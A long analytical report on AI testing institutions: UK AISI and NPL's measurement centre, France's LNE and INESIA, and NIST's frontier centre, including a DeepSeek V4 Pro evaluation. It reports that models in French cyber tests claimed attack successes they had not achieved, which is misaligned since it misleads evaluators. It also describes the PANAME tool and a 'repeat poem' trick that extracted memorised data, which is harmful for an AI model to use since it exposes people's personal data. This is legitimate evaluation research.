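AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets", above which a further increase no longer lets a model complete harder tasks. Evaluators would then know when they had done enough testing with the tools they used. Elicitation can show that a model has an ability, but it can't show that a model lacks one, because better tools or instructions might bring it out.

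Figures other than the maximum are also useful. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high budgets indicate what well-funded attackers could do, while those at low budgets indicate what people with little money could do. For a hospital choosing a chatbot, knowing how it performs under ordinary conditions is more useful than knowing the best that a team of specialists can get out of it.

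### The Centre for AI Measurement

NPL's new centre starts from that more ordinary problem. According to DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the contract is worth £10.5 million before tax and runs from April 2026 to March 2030. DSIT awarded it to NPL without a tender, on the grounds that there were no competing suppliers "for technical reasons" and no reasonable alternative.

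That justification makes sense for metrology, since Britain has only one national metrology institute. It is weaker for finding better ways to test AI, which universities, private firms and AISI also do.

The contract requires NPL to speed up the creation of new testing tools, research good practice and performance measures, help companies develop assurance products, and share knowledge across the sector. The research is to have "a focus on highly capable AI systems". The notice doesn't define the phrase, but it would naturally include frontier models.

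NPL describes the work a little differently. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists three programme areas:

- advancing the measurement science behind AI testing and evaluation;
- helping industry to develop, test and apply assurance methods in real settings;
- improving coordination, knowledge-sharing and skills among the organisations involved.

Highly capable systems don't appear in this list. They may well fall under the first area, but NPL could also devote the programme to medical devices and factory inspection systems, where it has more experience. DSIT's targets wouldn't prevent that. They include at least three research outputs a year and at least three joint research projects or industry events in total. A laboratory of NPL's size should meet these easily, and they don't measure whether anyone uses what NPL produces.

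In September 2026 NPL asked for evidence on which testing problems the centre should tackle first. The questionnaire was open to developers, assurance firms, researchers, regulators, standards bodies and organisations that buy or use AI (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). NPL asked them what they could not currently test, what prevented them and where public support would help. It limited the questionnaire to technical matters such as methods, measures, tools and test facilities. The call closed on 9 October.

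The official launch followed a month later, on 10 November. The agenda listed two short talks on "AI measurement protocols", one by James Adams, who works on NPL's face-recognition tests, and one by Paul Duncan, who leads its informatics group. It gave only the talks' titles. A measurement protocol would set out what to measure, under which conditions, and how to calculate the uncertainty. The centre's first real product will be a published protocol that another laboratory can follow without NPL's help.

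AISI started work faster than the centre. It had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024, three months after it opened, though it had inherited a team from the Frontier AI Taskforce. Five months into its contract, the centre was still asking people what they needed, but this makes NPL less likely to develop a measurement that nobody wants.

### Comparing the budgets

The centre's £10.5 million, spread evenly over four years, comes to about £2.6 million a year. AISI's £66 million is 25 times as much. If a scientist costs, say, £130,000 a year including overheads, £2.6 million pays for about 20 people.

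The ratio is good evidence of which work the government considers urgent. It also limits the centre, which could not run a programme like AISI's even with the same access to models.

The £66 million funds a whole institute, while the £2.6 million is one contract at a laboratory that also gets money for AI work from other sources, including the Home Office and the National Measurement System. Hospitals, regulators and companies also pay for tests of the products they use or sell. The £66 million, in turn, probably leaves out most of the cost of the national supercomputers that AISI can use. The two figures therefore do not show that Britain spends 25 times as much on frontier testing as on all other AI testing.

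The ratio also does not measure value for money. A method for stating the uncertainty of a test score might cost a few salaries and improve thousands of tests if it is widely used, but it would be poor value if nobody adopted it.

### Can metrology be applied to general-purpose models?

NPL's case begins with the way AI differs from other software. In *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024) compare AI systems with a program that sorts numbers, which has one correct output, so any other output means there is a bug. An AI system makes some wrong decisions even when it works as intended, so testers measure the proportion it gets right, and that proportion can change with new data. Metrologists routinely estimate quantities that vary and state how uncertain their estimates are.

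In AISI's own results, changing the token limit can raise a time horizon from 2 hours to 14, so nobody can compare two laboratories' figures without knowing the conditions behind each. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to state their protocol and to compare models over the same range of budgets, as a metrologist would ask of any measurement.

A more basic objection than poor record-keeping is that there is no agreed quantity to measure. AISI measures a model's hacking ability by the share of puzzles it solves, the number of steps it completes and the length of task it can handle, and these measures may rank models differently. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, has described the practical difficulties of choosing any one measure of ability. Its analysis suggests that a raw score is good enough if spending more hardly changes it, but that otherwise the measure must account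 for spending. The Microsoft researcher de Wynter argues that evaluators should judge models task by task rather than by broad class of ability.

Some established quantities in metrology are also defined by a procedure. The Rockwell hardness of steel, for example, is calculated from how deep a standard point sinks into the metal under set forces. Laboratories all over the world agree on it because they follow the same procedure. "Steps completed on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens" could work the same way.

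Engineers care about Rockwell hardness because long experience connects it with wear and strength. No comparable experience connects a model's score on The Last Ones with the damage the model could do to a real, defended company. Ministers want to know about that damage, and a protocol would only make the score repeatable.

AI testing also lacks a reference standard. A thermometer's chain of calibrations ends at the international temperature scale, but no such scale exists for ability. AISI instead uses the time that human experts take to complete a task. It has timed experts on a little over a third of its short hacking tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. AISI accepts that other experts might be faster or slower. A metrologist would say that this reference has a large and mostly unknown uncertainty.

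A partial solution would be to use an old open-weight model as the reference, since anyone can download one and keep it unchanged. Each laboratory could test that model first, and a score that differed from the agreed value would show that something was wrong with the laboratory's equipment or settings. But newer models benefit more from large budgets and may respond differently to tools, so a set-up that gives the right score for the old model could still give too low a score for a new one.

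Scores also depend on the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts. In joint tests by several countries' institutes, AISI noted that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". Evaluators can partly address this by reporting the conditions along with the score, just as people state the air pressure when they give the boiling point of water. AISI does this for tokens by plotting performance against token budget. This works for boiling points because physicists know which conditions affect them and by how much. Evaluators keep discovering new conditions that matter, so they can report every setting they know about and still miss an important one.

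For a laboratory used to standards that last for decades, the hardest problem may be how quickly AI tests become outdated. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest short-form tasks on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI can now calculate a time horizon for the best models only by keeping the limit artificially low. If time horizons kept doubling every 4.7 months, they would grow more than a thousandfold during the centre's four-year contract. AISI warns that the trend is not a fixed law. But even a much slower trend would outpace the traditional way of writing standards, which *Metrology as a cornerstone for trustworthy AI*, from the Dutch metrology institute VSL, describes as a time-consuming search for consensus.

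Metrologists could respond by standardising the method and replacing the tasks. The rules for reporting budgets, calculating intervals and checking for broken tools don't depend on which tasks a test contains. Evaluators could link an old set of tasks to a new one by running the same models on both. This works only while some models score between the floor and the ceiling of both sets, so evaluators need the new tasks ready before the old ones become too easy.

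Secrecy makes all of this more difficult. A metrology institute publishes its procedures so that others can repeat them. AISI keeps many of its hacking tasks private, which is reasonable because a developer could train a model on published tasks. According to de Wynter's slides, models have often memorised well-known benchmarks, a problem that doesn't arise when testing the hardness of steel. Laboratories could share private tasks under an agreement, but outsiders would then have to take more on trust.

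### What the metrologists concede

NPL had its own doubts before it got the contract. In October 2025 it invited people from government, industry and universities to a two-day meeting at Bushy House, part of its site in Teddington. NPL's *Bushy House Scientific meetings* lists the questions for the meeting, including which measurement standards AI needs and whether anyone can develop them, which is rarely in doubt for length or temperature.

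Wright, Clarke and colleagues (2026) wrote up the meeting in *Getting the Measure of AI*. Stacie Hoffmann, who now heads the centre, set out the meeting's main points in an article with the same title. In it, she concedes that the gap between advanced research and trustworthy technology is growing. Organisations that want to use AI, she writes, don't know how to evaluate it, which metrics to choose, how to make sure it is safe and fair, or who should be accountable. Levene and colleagues had made a related concession in 2024. They proposed metrics for technical matters such as robustness and for partly social ones such as fairness between groups, but treated purely social principles such as accountability as beyond what metrics can capture.

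The meeting produced five principles. Two of them, clear communication and transparency, would apply to almost any technology. The other three respond to the objections. To address the problem of what to measure, the metrologists say assurance should depend on the system's purpose and on what happens if it fails. They would also move from measuring models to measuring the effects of whole systems in the real world. Because tests go out of date, they want checks throughout a system's life, with results feeding back into its design.

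These replies make sense for a hospital or a bank, but they help less with a general-purpose model before its release, when it has no single purpose and has had no effects yet. Someone still has to decide whether it is safe to let millions of people use it for purposes that nobody has listed. If NPL follows its own principles, it will concentrate on particular uses, and it will meet the contract's focus on highly capable systems by testing products built on frontier models more often than the models themselves.

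Hoffmann also argues that metrology can do for AI what it did for aviation and medicines. The comparison supports careful measurement in general but doesn't settle the dispute over frontier models, because aircraft engineers could measure forces and temperatures whose meaning everyone agreed on, and they knew what an aircraft was for.

### How far the two bodies work together

There is little sign of joint work between AISI and NPL. AISI's published list of its work up to 26 October 2026 includes projects with its US counterpart, the NCSC, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, and agreements with Germany and Australia, but nothing with NPL. The two could be cooperating without publicity.

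AISI took part in the centre's launch. The agenda listed Oliver Jones, AISI's deputy director for strategy and international work, on a panel about measurement science with speakers from the Turing Institute, a standards group and a manufacturing research centre. An NPL scientist chaired the panel.

So far, the rest is only planned. DSIT's contract requires the centre to coordinate knowledge-sharing among people who work on AI assurance and measurement, and Think Digital Partners' *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) reported that the centre would bring together bodies from across government. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to work with developers and others on good practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". NPL has long experience of turning good practice into standards, partly through the AI Standards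 Hub, so this would be an obvious area for it and AISI to cooperate.

The two bodies could also end up competing to support assurance firms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to be central to the British assurance industry. They propose that it develop Inspect, its free testing software, into a common tool and help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. UKAS, the national accreditation body, would then check those firms. They accept that AISI would need a wider mandate, but argue that no other public body is better placed for the role. They published their proposal a week after NPL launched a centre whose contract already covers support for assurance firms.

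AISI has the better claim to the software, which several other institutes already use. It has also developed statistical methods that one might expect from a metrology institute, including one for checking whether AI graders are reliable and another for deciding when a test has run long enough. NPL is better at writing procedures that outsiders can follow, and it doesn't need frontier developers' goodwill for most of its work.

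A small joint project could show whether that advantage matters for frontier models. AISI could write a full protocol for one of its simulated attacks, and NPL could run it on the same model without further help from AISI. If their scores agreed within the stated uncertainty, other laboratories would have a good reason to adopt the protocol. If the scores didn't agree, the two bodies would have found a condition that the protocol left out.

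## France's testing laboratory LNE and its place in the national AI institute

The French government included its metrology institute, LNE, in the national AI institute, INESIA, when it founded INESIA in early 2025. Britain has kept its equivalent institutes separate. LNE brought a robot-testing laboratory, a certification scheme and more than 15 years' experience of evaluating AI. However, the joint work that INESIA's members published in December 2026 lists only the other three members as authors.

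### The AI evaluation laboratory

LNE's AI laboratory, LE.IA, has three test platforms, which differ in how much of the tested machine is real.

On its all-software Simulation platform, LNE can put a robot's algorithm through several million variations of a scene and repeat any of them exactly. The simulation leaves out the processing time of the robot's own computer, so a robot that recognises a staircase correctly but too late could still score well.

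The Immersion platform puts the actual robot or camera in the middle of a curved screen. LNE's *Rapport d’activité 2021* describes a room 9 metres square and 7 metres high, with a screen 6 metres across and 4.2 metres high. Software projects a flat, a street or a field, and varies the light, the weather and the people walking about. Motion-capture cameras follow the robot, and a digital copy makes the same movements in the simulated scene, so the view changes as the robot moves. The robot runs on its own computer and battery, which lets LNE measure how quickly it reacts.

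The Action platform is a physical facility with rough ground, mazes, handles and valves, based on modules from NIST, and a climatic chamber for testing robots at different temperatures.

None of the three test environments is enough by itself, as Stéphane Jourdain, who headed LNE's medical testing division, explained in *France’s Plans for AI Evaluation*, a May 2024 interview in DirectIndustry. A physical mock-up of a nursing home is realistic, but the result might change on a different staircase. Simulation can cover many staircases but is less realistic. The projection room is a compromise between the two and works best for cameras. A sensor that measures distance by laser or sound would detect a screen about 3 metres away unless LNE fed it simulated data.

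How much weight to give a simulated test is therefore a research question in itself. LNE studied it in Prissma, a French project to design an approval scheme for AI in automated vehicles. As part of the project, LNE also had to work out how to certify the quality of the simulations.

In 2021 LNE planned to finish the projection room in 2022, but it opened in May 2024. The plan included a state subsidy of €390,000, which was to cover nearly half the investment in the laboratory. Jourdain put the room's cost at about €1.5 million. That is not much more than a conventional vibration rig costs, but most small robot makers could not afford it.

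Data is the scarce resource in tests that don't need a robot. LNE's staff define the task, collect examples, have people label them with the right answers, run the system and compare its output with the labels. LNE has its own software for organising the data (Datomatic) and comparing the results (Evalomatic). LNE usually collects new data even when the customer offers some, because a supplier may have chosen examples that suit its product. Jourdain said an image test needs at least thousands of pictures, and that publicly funded datasets can be out of date within six months.

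### The ROSE challenge

LNE's best-documented field test is the ROSE challenge, a competition for weeding robots. Three French ministries and the national research funding agency, ANR, launched it in 2017 as part of a plan to halve pesticide use. Machines could already hoe between crop rows. ROSE dealt with the harder task of weeding within the row, in a 10 cm wide strip where weeds grow among the crop plants.

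ANR chose four teams. LNE and the agricultural research institute INRAE tested their robots every year on a four-hectare site at Montoldre in central France. Regnier, Avrin and colleagues (2021) describe the set-up in *Validation de méthodologies d’évaluation de solutions de désherbage autonomes*. Contractors sowed maize in rows 75 cm apart and beans in rows 37.5 cm apart, and added 27 weed seeds per metre of row. They used two weeds that spread sideways (wild mustard and chamomile) and two that grow upright (ryegrass and goosefoot). The organisers assigned the plots at random and weeded another plot with herbicide for comparison.

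Each robot had three tasks:

| Task | What the robot did | What the organisers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Photographed a shared row and labelled the plants automatically | Agreement with human labels on 250 randomly chosen images |
| Weeding | Removed weeds marked with yellow discs among crops marked with blue ones | Share of weeds destroyed and of crops left intact |
| Whole job | Weeded 23 metres of row with no markers | The same shares, plus working speed and degree of automation |

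Dividing the work like this helps explain a failure. If a robot weeds well when discs mark the plants and badly when they don't, the fault is probably in its detection or decisions rather than its weeding tool.

Two people counted the plants independently, and a third stepped in if their counts differed by more than 10%. That tolerance has little effect on the weed results. If a robot reduces 500 weeds to 100, a 10% error in the second count changes the share destroyed from 80% to 78%. The tolerance matters more for crops. At the stated spacing, 10 metres of two-row maize contains about 133 plants, so the counts could differ by 13 without anyone checking, which is more than the 7 or so plants that a robot would kill if it destroyed 5% of the crop. The coloured discs probably kept the real disagreement much smaller, but a tighter limit for crops would have taken little extra work.

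The four teams helped design the tests during the first six months, which made it easier for them to accept the results. Because they were rivals, no team could easily shape the rules in its own favour. The organisers changed the row spacing and weed density between campaigns as the robots improved, so a better score in a later year may partly reflect a different test.

The last campaign ended in February 2022, according to a timetable by Barbosa, one of the LNE organisers. LaBRI announced in *Challenge Rose-BipBip* that BipBip had won. ANR's *Precision Imaging and Tool-block for Early In-row Hoeing* describes the team's plan for a hoe that uses images and distance measurements to steer itself along a single row.

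BipBip beat three rivals under the same rules. A farmer would also want to know how it compares with herbicide, which the sprayed plot was meant to show. *Robotique et capteurs au service d'Ecophyto* (Barbosa and Da Costa, 2019) places such campaigns at levels 3 to 7 of the nine-level scale engineers use for technical maturity. The machines at those levels are mostly prototypes, and approving a product for sale would take more evidence.

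In June 2022, LNE and INRAE helped two Milan universities run a European contest for weeding robots at Montoldre. Losavio (2022), in *Autonomous robots, a competition to test their performance*, called it the first official one for field crops. The test is still available on a permanent bench at INRAE's site, which developers can book all year round.

### What the 1,500 evaluations cover

LNE (2025) reports that it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems in language processing, image processing and robotics. It doesn't say how many of these involved language models or agents.

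It is probably small. LNE's language work began long before chatbots. LNE lists test campaigns on speech recognition, translation, identifying people in television programmes, and judging whether two recordings are of the same speaker. These tests were demanding, but a person could write down the right answers in advance. When Jourdain gave his interview in 2024, LNE was still assembling a team for generative AI.

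The total also rose surprisingly fast. In March 2024 LNE counted just over 950 evaluations, or about 60 a year since 2008. Eleven months later the total had passed 1,500, which would mean about 50 a month. LNE may have become much busier, or it may have started to count differently, for example by counting every run of every system. Without a definition of an evaluation, the figure is good evidence that LNE has long experience, but it doesn't reliably show how much work LNE does now.

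LNE also says it has specialised in "AI metrology" for more than 15 years. But Jourdain said in 2024 that "we're not yet engaged in AI metrology", which was true in the strict sense of metrology. He explained that standards define the test methods for physical products and that nothing equivalent existed for AI.

### Certifying the developer's process

In 2021 LNE created a certification for the way companies develop AI. LNE's *Certification de processus pour l'intelligence artificielle* describes requirements for the design, development, evaluation and maintenance of any system that uses machine learning. LNE reviews the company's documents and audits its work, and a review committee considers the file before LNE decides whether to grant the certificate. LNE audits the company again after 12 and 24 months, and the company must renew the certificate after three years.

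An auditor checks, for example, that the developer didn't train a system on the data used to test it, a mistake that can make a poor system look excellent. But a company can follow a good process and still build a system that doesn't work well enough. Jourdain said the certificate doesn't mean an AI is effective, safe or ethical, and called it "a starting point but far from sufficient".

LNE's sales material tells developers that certification lets them show that they meet their customers' requirements for performance, safety, regulatory compliance and ethics. A hospital that read this could easily mistake the certificate for a finding about the product.

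LNE has several roles that might conflict. It calls itself the only organisation in France that offers both testing and certification for AI. It wrote the requirements for its own certificate and sits on the committees that write French, European and international AI standards. It also sells training, advice on regulation and help choosing metrics. A laboratory in this position could favour requirements that suit its own services, or hesitate to fail a company it had advised.

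LNE cites several safeguards:

- It is a public body, independent of any particular interest, and specialises strictly in evaluation.
- It tests systems as "black boxes", without seeing the code, and diagnoses faults without telling developers how to fix them.
- Developers, evaluators and users of AI helped to write the certification requirements, and LNE invited outside comments on the draft.

The last of these safeguards is the most convincing, because outsiders could object to a self-serving requirement. Public ownership removes shareholder pressure, but LNE still earns fees from the companies it judges. Its refusal to prescribe fixes keeps it from evaluating its own work, although helping a customer choose the metrics comes close to doing so. These safeguards leave open whether the staff who advise a company may later test or certify its product. A simple published rule against this would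 deal with the worst of the conflict.

Customers also decide what LNE tests. Jourdain said they mostly want to know whether a product is effective, and that LNE can't insist on a safety test that no law requires. In ROSE the state was the customer, and it set one test for everybody. When a manufacturer pays, a good report may cover only the questions the manufacturer chose.

### Test duration and the pace of new models

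The EU subsidises some of LNE's commercial tests through its testing and experimentation facilities, networks of laboratories where small companies can test AI products at a reduced price. France won a part in all five of the EU's tenders for these facilities, according to ActuIA (2024), and LNE coordinates the French partners in three. Jourdain put the usual discount for small firms at 20 to 40%.

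The network for farming and food is called agrifoodTEF. In agrifoodTEF's *Performance evaluation of AI and robotics based on physical testing environments*, LNE offers to test a robot or AI system in its laboratory. The work takes 3 to 12 months, depending on how complex the system is and how many parameters the customer wants to test. LNE's experts first meet the customer to agree a strategy and procedure, then carry out the tests and write a report.

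Testing on the weeding bench at Montoldre is much faster, taking 2 to 4 weeks according to agrifoodTEF's *Qualification of Intelligent Weeding Technologies*. The bench's task and measurements are already fixed, whereas LNE adapts its facility, procedure and metrics to each customer. Much of LNE's longer period is therefore probably spent deciding what to measure and preparing the test.

Waiting even 12 months for a test report may be acceptable for a weeding robot, which a farmer will keep for years and use for only part of each year. That would be far too long for a frontier model, because few people would still be using the model when the report came out. At the doubling rate that Britain's AISI estimated, the length of hacking task that the best models can complete grows by more than half in three months and nearly sixfold in twelve.

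The robot maker has a milder version of this problem, since it can update the software soon after the test. Process certification helps because it applies to the developer's methods and not to one version of the product, but it can't show that the new version works.

LNE could test each new general-purpose model in days if it prepared the tasks and scoring in advance. If the tasks stay useful for six months, as Jourdain suggested some data does, LNE would have to replace them about twice a year. It would need steady funding to do so before any customer asked.

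### INESIA

In May 2024, President Macron announced a national centre for evaluating AI, which he wanted to become one of the largest in the world. Jourdain expected LNE and Inria, the national research institute for computer science, to set up its structure by that summer. He said the centre would develop test methods, offer facilities to companies and run a regular international campaign to measure general-purpose models.

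The Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA), which the government inaugurated on 31 January 2025, has a stronger emphasis on security. Two government departments lead it. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) works for the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise belongs to the economy ministry. The researchers and engineers come from four member organisations:

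- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, which is itself part of the SGDSN;
- Inria, which contributes research;
- PEReN, a government unit of data specialists who help regulators to examine digital services;
- LNE, which contributes testing and certification.

INESIA's official tasks are to evaluate how reliable models are, make advanced models secure and support regulation. A federation can start with its members' existing staff, computers and test equipment, but each member keeps its own priorities and budget. In September 2026, for example, Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating AI (LaLIST, *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA*, 2026). It did so in its separate role as manager of national research programmes.

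On 7 December 2026 INESIA held a scientific meeting to present its work. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* lists four areas: whether models can contribute to a cyberattack, AI agents, how much sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry models reveal, and how models respond to competing narratives in public debate. ANSSI describes the work on agents in exactly the same words as the cyberattack work, so it is hard to tell what the agent tests add. All four areas serve national security. The list does not include medical devices, vehicles or farm robots, the products LNE knows best.

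### Has the federation produced joint results?

INESIA's members published two pieces of joint work that day, 22 months after the inauguration. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) presented the institute's output as part of an attempt by France to gain influence in AI safety because it is far behind the United States and China in building models.

ANSSI, Inria and PEReN wrote a technical report on what AI can do in cybersecurity. They had models look for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and attack a replica of a road tunnel, where the models took control of the fans. Boero (2026) reports in *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux* that some results were impressive, but that the models also claimed successes they had not achieved. An evaluator therefore has to check the target rather than rely on a model's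 account of an attack, for example by measuring whether the fans changed speed.

The other publication is PANAME, a free software library that attacks a model to test whether it has memorised personal data. ANSSI, Inria and PEReN made it with the CNIL, the French data protection authority, which isn't a member of INESIA. Lausson (2026), in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*, recalls that asking ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" was enough to make it reproduce stored data. Companies and regulators can run PANAME themselves, so it may be more useful than a report on models that their developers will soon replace.

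The federation has produced joint results, but ANSSI does not name LNE as an author of the report, and Lausson does not list it among PANAME's publishers. LNE may have contributed to the work on biology, chemistry or public debate, or given advice without credit. Its absence from the tunnel test is still surprising, because connecting an AI system to physical equipment and measuring what happens is very close to what LNE does with robots.

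As a member of the national institute, INESIA, LNE has a formal place in frontier testing, but it has so far had no visible part in the published results. INESIA's aims for 2027 may not change that. They include better evaluation methods, French expertise in attacking models, incident analysis, closer ties with other French evaluators and more technical work with foreign institutes. LNE could contribute to several of these, particularly the methods, but none specifically concerns certification or AI in physical products.

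## NIST: a measurement institute with a frontier centre inside it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has both kinds of tester. Its Information Technology Laboratory has evaluated software for decades, and a separate centre has tested frontier models since November 2023. The two use similar methods, but the laboratory publishes rankings of named products, while the centre has published few of its findings on American models.

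### The face-recognition tests

NIST began evaluating automated recognition in the late 1960s, starting with fingerprint matching, according to its draft history of its AI measurement work. Its best-known tests are of face recognition. They first compared commercial products in 2000 and have run continuously since 2017.

A developer sends NIST its algorithm as finished software with a standard interface. NIST runs the algorithm on its own computers, using photographs the developer never sees, such as visa and police custody pictures. It then publishes the error rates under the developer's name. The developer can submit an improved version later, so the rankings stay more current than those from a single competition would.

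NIST can also run very large tests because it uses government photographs. In 2019 it reported testing 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million pictures of more than 8 million people. When the algorithms compared two pictures to decide whether they showed the same person, many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Such false matches are rare, so NPL's 401 volunteers were too few to measure their rate precisely.

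### A sealed test for other kinds of AI

In July 2026 NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which applies the same approach to many other tasks. NIST (2026) invites data providers to submit an original dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. It also invites model providers to submit AI models, which it tests in the order they arrive. A genomics laboratory could learn how well leading models read its images without building a test itself, and developers could see how their models compare on data they can't have trained on.

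The first three tasks in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, and involve models that take both pictures and text. NIST wants to reach hundreds of tasks eventually and to publish a leaderboard with the uncertainty of each score, but AITE started with results from a single model.

Secret test data don't stay fully secret if developers can submit models repeatedly. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each of which would get 80% of such questions right in the long run. On a test of 400 questions, luck alone would put the best of the 20 at about 84%, provided the versions don't all make the same mistakes. The developer could then advertise that version's score, even though it is no better than the others. NIST can prevent this by limiting how often each developer submits and by replacing old questions.

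Keeping test data secret is also harder with frontier models than with face recognition. Face-recognition algorithms are fairly small, and companies are willing to hand them over. A frontier model needs many expensive chips to run and may be its developer's most valuable secret. If the developer won't hand it over, a tester has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the company could in principle keep them. NIST's *FAQs* promise to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, the government's category for material that is sensitive but not secret. OpenAI may find that promise less reassuring than a university would.

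In March 2026 NIST's frontier centre agreed to do research with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on data that its owners don't want to share. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as rigorous tests in which the data, the model or the questions stay confidential. If the research succeeds, AITE could use the methods too.

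NIST warns against expecting a model's score on AITE's few tasks to carry over to new data. Its researchers took a similar view of the whole field in their draft history, where they wrote that no single measurement could cover all of AI. They added that NIST couldn't test every application separately either, so it would concentrate on those with the greatest need. Other NIST programmes focus more directly on how people use AI. NIST launched ARIA in May 2024 to test AI together with its social setting, and in August 2026 it introduced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing AI's real-world effects (NIST, 2026).

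### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 its name had changed again to the current one, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre has stayed inside NIST throughout.

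The centre still tests the same kind of system, although "super intelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "super intelligence agent" as typically consisting of at least one generative model and software that gives it tools. An ordinary coding assistant would meet this definition. It is odd for a measurement institute to adopt a term that implies a very high level of ability without specifying that level.

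NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current remit. The centre is industry's main government contact for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for backdoors. It represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and works with NIST staff to ensure US "dominance" of international standards.

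In NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), the original institute described its work as offering developers guidelines and safety mechanisms for the responsible design and use of advanced AI. When Lutnick renamed it in 2025, he said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

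Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from safety to "secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because he promised national security standards that would not limit anyone. MacKenzie published a more favourable reaction in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which welcomed the fact that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name.

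The later record supports the second view as far as testing goes, because the centre went on to sign more agreements and test more models. But the new duties gave it a stake in some of its own results. Staff who have to promote American dominance can still measure a Chinese model accurately, but readers in other countries will want to check their work, and they can do that only if the centre publishes its methods.

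Politicians also choose who runs the centre. In April 2026 the administration dropped its plan to appoint a former Anthropic researcher as director. NIST was quoting Chris Fall as director less than two weeks after The Daily Signal reported that decision.

### Agreements with developers

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic from its time as the AI Safety Institute. The new agreements let the centre test models before and after release and do research with the companies. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. When a model refuses every dangerous request, testers learn little about what it could do if someone got around the refusals.

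By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Specialists from other agencies can take part through an interagency task force on national security, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

The total of 40 evaluations shows that companies cooperate, but it doesn't measure what the tests achieved. NIST doesn't say how large each evaluation was, how many models the evaluations covered or whether any developer changed a model as a result. It says only that the agreements support voluntary improvements to products.

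Most of the evaluations the centre has published under its own name concern Chinese models. NIST's list of the centre's work includes two evaluations of DeepSeek's models, the first of which covered several models, and assessments of two models from Z.ai. NIST also evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. All these companies release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so the centre can download the models and report on them without anyone's permission. The government's AI Action Plan also directs the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, as NIST explained in the first DeepSeek report.

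### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind the American frontier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives the share of tasks that each model solved:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
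| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
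| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

To combine these results, the centre borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that model i solves task j is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

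The centre estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the scores. It reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 28, while Claude Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving, Opus would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

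To make the comparison fair, the centre chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and gave all the models the same tools and limits. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that its copy of the model was working properly. The centre stressed a finding in DeepSeek's favour, which suggests that it was not only trying to make American products look good. DeepSeek cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model on price and ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where the centre could compare them.

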